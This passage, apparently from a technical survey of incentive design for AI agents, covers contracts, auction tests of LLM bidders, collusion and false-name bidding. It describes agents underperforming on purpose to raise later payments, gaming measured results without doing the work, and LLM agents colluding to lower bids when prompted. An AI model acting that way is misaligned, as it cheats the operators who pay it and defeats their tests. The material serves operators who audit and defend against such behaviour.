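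Suppose a cheap model has $M = 60\%$ and $\tau = 0.05$, and a better one has $M = 90\%$ and $\tau = 0.1$. If the agent's share is 42%, it uses the better model, accuracy is 69%, and the principal keeps value worth 39.8 percentage points. If the share is 41%, the agent switches to the cheap model, accuracy falls to 53%, and the principal keeps 31.1 points. The agent gains less than 0.1 points by switching. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formulas to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and simple learning algorithms for the principal and the agent ended up close to the predicted contracts.

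An agent may also misjudge its own prospects. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that infers from an agent's choices which of several possible models of the environment the agent uses. In the paper's simulations, the principal had to promise more to agents with wrong models but paid out less, because the agents overestimated how often they would collect. In the example with effort and idleness, an agent that believes effort succeeds only 70% of the time will not work for less than 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. A payment of 1.05 would not get this agent to work, even though it includes a margin.

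When agents' types are unknown and each round brings a new agent, learning a detailed contract can take very long. Dütting and colleagues report that with $m$ outcomes, the total loss over $S$ rounds grows at least as fast as $S^{1-1/(m+2)}$, compared with $S^{2/3}$ for linear contracts. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, these expressions are about 316,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Each loss is measured against the best contract of the same kind, so the best linear contract may still earn less than the best detailed one.

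Agents in a team may free-ride on each other's effort. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) gives the smallest share of the reward that keeps a team member working as its cost of effort divided by the amount its effort adds to the chance of success. Suppose a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 if nobody works, 0.6 if one agent works and 0.9 if two do, and effort costs each agent 0.1. A lone agent needs a share of 0.1/0.5 = 20%. In a team of two, each needs 0.1/0.3 = 33%, because its effort adds only 0.3 to the chance of success when the other is already working. A policy that gives each agent 20% will therefore pass a test with one agent but fail with two. The operator is also better off hiring one agent, since it then keeps 0.48 on average instead of 0.30.

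*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains a network to produce contracts for several agents whose actions are hidden, and says that no practical algorithm for this existed before. Training assumes that the agents reach one particular approximate equilibrium, but independently trained agents may reach another. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains the principal and several different agents together, using linear contracts. An operator would still need to test either trained policy with agents not used in its training.

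### Testing a frozen policy

The check follows Ivanov and colleagues' validation, with a few additions. For each agent, the quantity to measure is

$$\text{gain} = \text{utility of the best policy found} - \text{utility of following the recommendations},$$

with the other agents' policies held fixed. Like measured regret, this is only a lower bound, because a better-trained agent might gain more.

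1. *Freeze the reward policy and train new agents against it.* Use several learning algorithms and random starts, and give the principal no access to the agents' networks. If the policy makes no recommendations, compare the agents with the behaviour its designer intended.
2. *Train for long enough.* At a payment of 0.98, idling gains only 0.016 per round, while luck moves the agent's payment by about 0.3. An agent needs roughly 2,700 trials of each action to detect the difference reliably. In small problems, a program can compute the best response exactly instead.
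3. *Check that the agents respond to payment at all.* *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Set all payments to zero and retrain. If the agents still work, their good behaviour under the real contract says nothing about the payments.
4. *Report what the principal loses, as well as what the agents gain.* In the example, these figures are 0.442 and 0.016. If an agent is indifferent, report the principal's result for its least favourable choice.
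5. *Measure the distance to the threshold.* Cut all payments by 1%, 2% and 5%, and retrain each time. If a cut of 1% makes agents stop working, the policy has almost no margin.
6. *Vary costs and beliefs.* A payment of 1.05 keeps agents working only while effort costs them at most 0.84.
7. *Allow every action that will be available in deployment.* This includes switching to a cheaper model and influencing the measured result without doing the work.
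8. *Train teams together.* Hold the others fixed to measure each agent's gain, first with the others following the recommendations and then with the policies they learned. The small Coin Game failed only the second of these tests.
9. *If the deployed policy keeps learning, repeat the test with updates switched on.* *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a model in which agents mislead a learning principal through false reports or misleading observations. An agent might work badly for a while to make a task look difficult, and collect higher payments afterwards.

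## Whether AI agents behave as the guarantee assumes

A DSIC policy makes honest reporting the best choice for each agent, but an agent may still misunderstand the rule and bid too little. Its owner may also enter it several times or coordinate with other owners, and testing one agent at a time cannot reveal the gains from doing so. Operators assume that none of this happens when they publish revenue and welfare figures for a truthful policy.

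### Language models in a second-price auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid VCG auction for one item, which amounts to a second-price auction. Three language-model agents had private values such as 40, 65 and 90. Bidding for the agent with a value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Both are older open-weight models.

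The item still went to the right agent in all 60 auctions, because any bid above 65 wins it at a price of 65. An operator that monitored only welfare would have seen no difference between the models. However, a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bidding 80, forgoing a gain of 10, and a bid of 100 would have beaten a rival bidding 95, at a loss of 5.

The experiment is narrow because the winner's value was always 90 and each model in effect answered one question 30 times. In an earlier run, Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful because the software recorded the first number in the model's answer as its bid, and that number was often part of its reasoning. A tester should read some raw answers before concluding that a model bids untruthfully.

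*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised in September 2026) compares five models with human bidders. Three copies of a model bid against each other, with values between 0 and 49. The table gives the average error in a second-price auction as a percentage of the average honest bid.

| Bidders | Number of bids | Average error | Direction of most errors |
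|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | reconstructed | 5.65% | above value |
| GPT-4o | 270 | 8.69% | below value |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 9.72% | above value |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 3.01% | below value |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 54.89% | below value |
| GPT-5 mini | 87 | 0.20% | almost no errors |

Shah and colleagues estimated the human figure from the summary statistics of published experiments. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and the three models above it in the table date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, reasons at length before it answers, and it bid almost perfectly.

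Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, read the short plans that older models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the model's own value for the item to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o bid 82% of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price ones, so it hardly responded to the payment rule.

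If every agent bids 88% of its value, the allocation stays the same and revenue falls by 12%. With a mix of models, the allocation can also become inefficient. If an agent with a value of 0.8 bids 0.704 and another bids its true value of 0.75, the second agent wins and welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The policy is still DSIC, and the first agent missed a gain of 0.05 because it underbid.

### Obvious strategyproofness

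An agent in a sealed second-price auction has to compare its options separately for each bid a rival might make to see that an honest bid is best. In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard that doesn't require such comparisons. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, at every point where an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

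The sealed auction fails this standard. An agent with a value of 0.8 may gain nothing if it bids honestly and loses, while a bid of 0.9 might win at a price of 0 and gain 0.8. The lie looks attractive if its best case is compared with the worst case of honest bidding, but it never does better than the honest bid against the same rival bid.

In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every agent either stays or leaves for good. The last one remaining pays the price at which its last rival left. When the price is 0.5, the agent with a value of 0.8 gets nothing if it leaves, and it can't do worse by staying until the price reaches 0.8. Once the price reaches 0.8, it still gets nothing if it leaves, and it can't do better by staying. Honesty is obviously best in this auction, although honest agents get the same allocation and pay the same price as in the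 sealed auction.

Some learned policies can also run as clock auctions. In the earlier MyersonNet example, the rule squared agent 1's bid, left agent 2's unchanged and gave the item to the agent with the higher result. In the clock version, the operator raises a common score and shows each agent its own price. Agent 1's price is the square root of the score, and agent 2's is the score itself. If agent 2 leaves at 0.6, agent 1 wins and pays about 0.775, as in the sealed version.

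Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats using four older models, with values again between 0 and 49. The table shows the average bid, or exit price, minus the true value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Shah and colleagues found a similar improvement when agents' values were correlated. GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to below 1% in a clock auction. Human bidders' error fell from 9.3% to between 3.5% and 5.8%, depending on the type of clock.

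Some of the benefit may come from how the auction is presented rather than from obviousness. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people bid better when they saw a clock and when they learned that others had dropped out. Bidding step by step made no significant difference by itself.

A clock auction also requires more decisions. With steps of 0.5, an agent with a value of 49 may have to make almost 100 decisions instead of one. In Shah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini never completed the procedure because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each step. An operator could let such a model name its exit price in advance, but the model would then be submitting a sealed bid.

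### How wording changes the bids

An operator that can't change the format can still change how it explains the rules. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 changes to the prompt for a sealed second-price auction. The table shows how some of these changes affected the average distance between bid and value for the four older models.

| Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the agent wins or loses | 3.20 | 1.29 |
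| States that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Tells the agent to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

Explaining the relevant fact improved bids, while asking agents to reason more about opponents made them worse. The two improvements are each statistically significant on their own, but they narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold after correcting for the 20 changes tested.

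The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether a change had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the statement about winning and paying repeated its point, although the bids improved. Asking for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable improvement in the bids. An auditor should therefore score the bids instead of the models' reasoning.

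Newer models need less help but can still misread a rule. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all now have successors. With the standard rules, these models' bids differed from the true value by only 0.03 on average. Another version of the rules described the same auction but defined an agent's "price to win" as the highest bid by anyone else. Economists developed this style of description to make it easier to see that truthful bidding is best.

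GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding their true values. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 0.12 to 2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to 8.7, about a third of the average value. In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, which is to bid two thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. A test of agents' behaviour is therefore informative only if it uses the model and the exact wording that the operator will use.

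### Matching agents to resources without payments

*Deferred acceptance* is a common way to assign places when nobody pays. Each agent ranks the places and applies to its favourite. Each place provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Since no place is final until the applications stop, an agent loses nothing by applying to its favourite first, and honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the applicants.

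Zhu and colleagues had the four older models rank four schools, with about 50 repetitions per condition. On average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, ranging from 1.0% for GPT-4o to 7.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling them that a rejection only moves an applicant on to its next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Asking them to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

Some priority orders, including the ones used here, allow an obviously strategyproof version of the mechanism, in which the agent answers questions about whether a particular school is its favourite among those left. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 16 wrong answers out of 194 and Gemma 3 27B gave 3 out of 210, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave none. A wrong answer to one question isn't comparable with a wrongly ordered pair in a full ranking, so these results don't show whether the simpler questions helped.

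In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that language-model agents ranked places honestly substantially more often than people did under two matching rules. They ran 100 trials per setting, each with five applicants and five places, and every agent knew all the others' preferences. In the human experiment they used for comparison, 45% to 55% of participants ranked honestly under deferred acceptance, and 65% to 70% did under a variant that gives applicants better places but is not strategyproof.

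Hoshino and colleagues expected agents to exploit the variant more than people do, but agents exploited it less. Top trading cycles is a strategyproof rule that lets applicants trade their priorities, yet agents were not always more honest under it than under the variant. Their honesty therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether lying would benefit them. An operator can't conclude from agents' honesty that its policy gives them a reason to report truthfully, because a model that optimises harder might start to lie.

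### Collusion

DSIC rules out gains by one agent acting alone, but two agents may still gain together. In the second-price auction with values of 0.8 and 0.4, the winner pays 0.4 if both agents bid truthfully. If the other agent bids 0 instead, the winner pays nothing. Together the agents gain the 0.4 that the operator loses.

The agents can keep to this arrangement without threats, because the one that bids 0 would lose money by outbidding the other. In a first-price auction, by contrast, the designated winner would want to bid close to 0, and the other agent could then win the item by bidding slightly more.

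A tester can measure this by extending regret to groups. For each pair of agents, the program searches for the two reports that maximise the pair's total utility, then subtracts the total they earn by reporting honestly. In the example, the pair gains 0.4. If a third agent bids 0.3, the gain falls to 0.1, because the winner then has to pay 0.3. A minimum price of 0.35 would reduce it to 0.05. The pair has nothing to gain only under rules such as a fixed price, which no report can change.

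Agents that learn independently don't necessarily find collusive arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated repeated auctions between simple reinforcement-learning bidders. The bidders settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, even though collusion is easier to sustain there.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested language-model agents, mainly Gemini Pro, on a rule that divides a resource in proportion to bids. Unlike in the earlier proportional example, each agent pays its whole bid. The rule is not truthful. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If one bids $x$ and the other $y$, the first gains

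$$\frac{2x}{x+y} - x.$$

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. In the equilibrium here, both agents bid 0.5. The table compares this with lower bids.

| Bids | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 gains | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 and 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

If both agents bid 0.1, they receive the same shares for a fifth of the cost. But either could gain another 0.31 by raising its bid to 0.35, so low bids last only if each agent expects to meet the other again and be punished for raising its bid.

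When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, bids converged to the equilibrium. When they told agents to maximise their total over several rounds, the agents changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their starting bids. In a third prompt, they explained that lowering all bids together saves money, recommended bids well below the equilibrium, and told agents to punish a high bid in the next round. Two agents given this prompt lowered their bids together over ten rounds without communicating.

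This shows that language models can carry out a collusive strategy that their owners describe to them. It is weak evidence that they would devise one on their own. The study did not compare the models with humans.

With more than two agents, low bids emerged only if everyone could see the individual bids. When agents saw only the total, they did not get close to the best joint outcome. An operator can therefore make collusion harder by not publishing individual bids. In this example, collusion changes only the payments. A university that cares about welfare might therefore tolerate it, but a commercial provider would lose 80% of its revenue.

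### False identities

An owner can also collude with itself. Suppose a provider sells machines A and B using VCG. A rival bids 10 for the pair and has no use for one machine alone. A second agent values the pair at 8. If the second agent bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 8.

If the agent enters as two bidders, one offering 10 for machine A and the other offering 10 for machine B, their combined offer of 20 wins both machines. Under VCG, each bidder pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value. Without the bidder for A, the others' total would be at most 10, either from the rival or from the bidder for B. With the bidder for A, the others' total is still 10, because the bidder for B wins. The bidder for A therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and so does the bidder for B.

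The agent gets both machines free and gains 8. The provider's revenue falls from 8 to 0, and welfare falls from 10 to 8. A search for profitable misreports would find none, because VCG has zero regret for each of the three bidders taken separately.

The agent doesn't have to know the rival's bid exactly. If each false bidder offers $b$, with $b$ between 5 and 10, each pays $10 - b$, for a total of $20 - 2b$. The trick is profitable for any $b$ above 6, because the total is then less than 8.

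Bidding under a second name doesn't help in a second-price auction for one item. The winner pays the highest bid from anyone else, and an extra identity only adds another bid. An agent with a value of 0.8 that faces a rival bid of 0.4 pays 0.4. If it also bids 0.6 under a second name, it pays 0.6. If the second name wins, it still pays at least the rival's bid. With several items and additive valuations, VCG is equivalent to a separate second-price auction for each item, so false names don't help there either. They help in the two-machine example because the rival needs both machines together, so each false bidder helps the other beat the rival.

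Rules without payments can be even more exposed to owners who enter more than once. Under a policy that gives each agent what it asks for up to a cap of 0.2, a single agent that doesn't want more than it needs has no reason to misreport. But an owner that needs 0.4 can enter twice and receive the full amount.

An owner can start ten copies of an AI agent in minutes, each with its own account, while a person who wanted ten identities in a traditional auction would need ten plausible bidders. Many owners will run several agents for legitimate reasons, so a provider can't treat every group of similar agents as fraud.

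The most direct remedy is to identify the owner behind each agent and treat all of that owner's bids as one. In the example, the pair's combined bid would be 20, and the owner would pay 10, the value the rival loses, so the owner would lose 2 by lying. If the provider can't identify owners, it can charge a fee for each account. The fee would have to exceed 8 to deter this lie, and it would also keep out honest agents with small tasks.

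An auditor can test a learned policy by letting one owner submit reports under two or three names and searching over all of those reports at once. The auditor then has to calculate the owner's total utility from the owner's true value for everything the names win together. The search should include names that win nothing, because their reports may still lower the price for another name.

### Checking for an equilibrium when the policy is not truthful

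If a policy doesn't make honesty the best choice, the operator has to ask whether the agents' actual strategies are stable. A *strategy* $\beta_i$ tells agent $i$ what to report for each possible type. The strategies form an *$\varepsilon$-equilibrium* if no type of any agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by reporting something else while the others keep their strategies. For agent $i$, the quantity to measure is

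$$\max_{v_i,\,r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r,\, \beta_{-i}(v_{-i})) - u_i(\beta_i(v_i),\, \beta_{-i}(v_{-i}))\big],$$

where $r$ ranges over the reports it could make, both utilities use its true type $v_i$, and the average is over the others' types. If every strategy is to report honestly, this is the measure of BIC violations by Balcan and colleagues.

If three agents with values drawn uniformly from [0,1] each bid 82% of their value in a first-price auction, as GPT-4o did on average, an agent with a value of 1 always wins and gains 0.18. If it bids 0.667 instead, it wins only when both rivals have values below 0.813, which happens 66% of the time, but it gains 0.333 when it wins, so its average gain rises to 0.220. No agent can improve its average gain by more than this 0.04 by switching, whatever its value, so the strategies form a 0.04-equilibrium. Honest bidding is further from an equilibrium,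 because the agent with a value of 1 would gain nothing and could get 0.148 by switching.

In practice, the tester has samples of bids instead of a formula. The test then takes four steps:

1. Draw types for the other agents and run the real agents on them to collect their reports.
2. For each of many types of the agent under test, compute its average utility from its own strategy and from every alternative report.
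3. Take the best alternative for each type and measure its gain again on a fresh sample. The gain on the original sample tends to be too high, because the tester picked the alternative that happened to do best there.
4. Report the largest gain, and repeat the test for every agent.

A grid of alternative reports can miss the best one if the others' bids cluster, as an earlier example showed. Language models' bids are likely to cluster. About 40% of the plans that Zhu and colleagues collected for sealed second-price auctions exactly matched another plan, including its bid, that the same model produced for the same value and prompt. When a single item is sold and the winner pays their own bid, the tester can avoid missing the best report by trying a bid just above each of the highest rival bids in the sample.

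There is no such shortcut with several items. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* tests a finite set of alternatives and gives conditions on the strategies and the distribution of types under which no untested alternative can be much better. Like the bounds by Balcan and colleagues, this guarantee weakens if small changes in a report often cause large jumps in utility.

An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is stable only while the other agents keep their strategies. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent can change its behaviour without any visible sign. Honesty would remain the best choice for everyone else under a DSIC policy, but their best reports may change if the policy isn't truthful. In the first-price example, if both rivals switched to a model that bids half its value, the best bid for an agent with a value of 1 would fall from 0.667 to just above 0.5.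 The operator would therefore have to repeat the test whenever a major owner changes its model.
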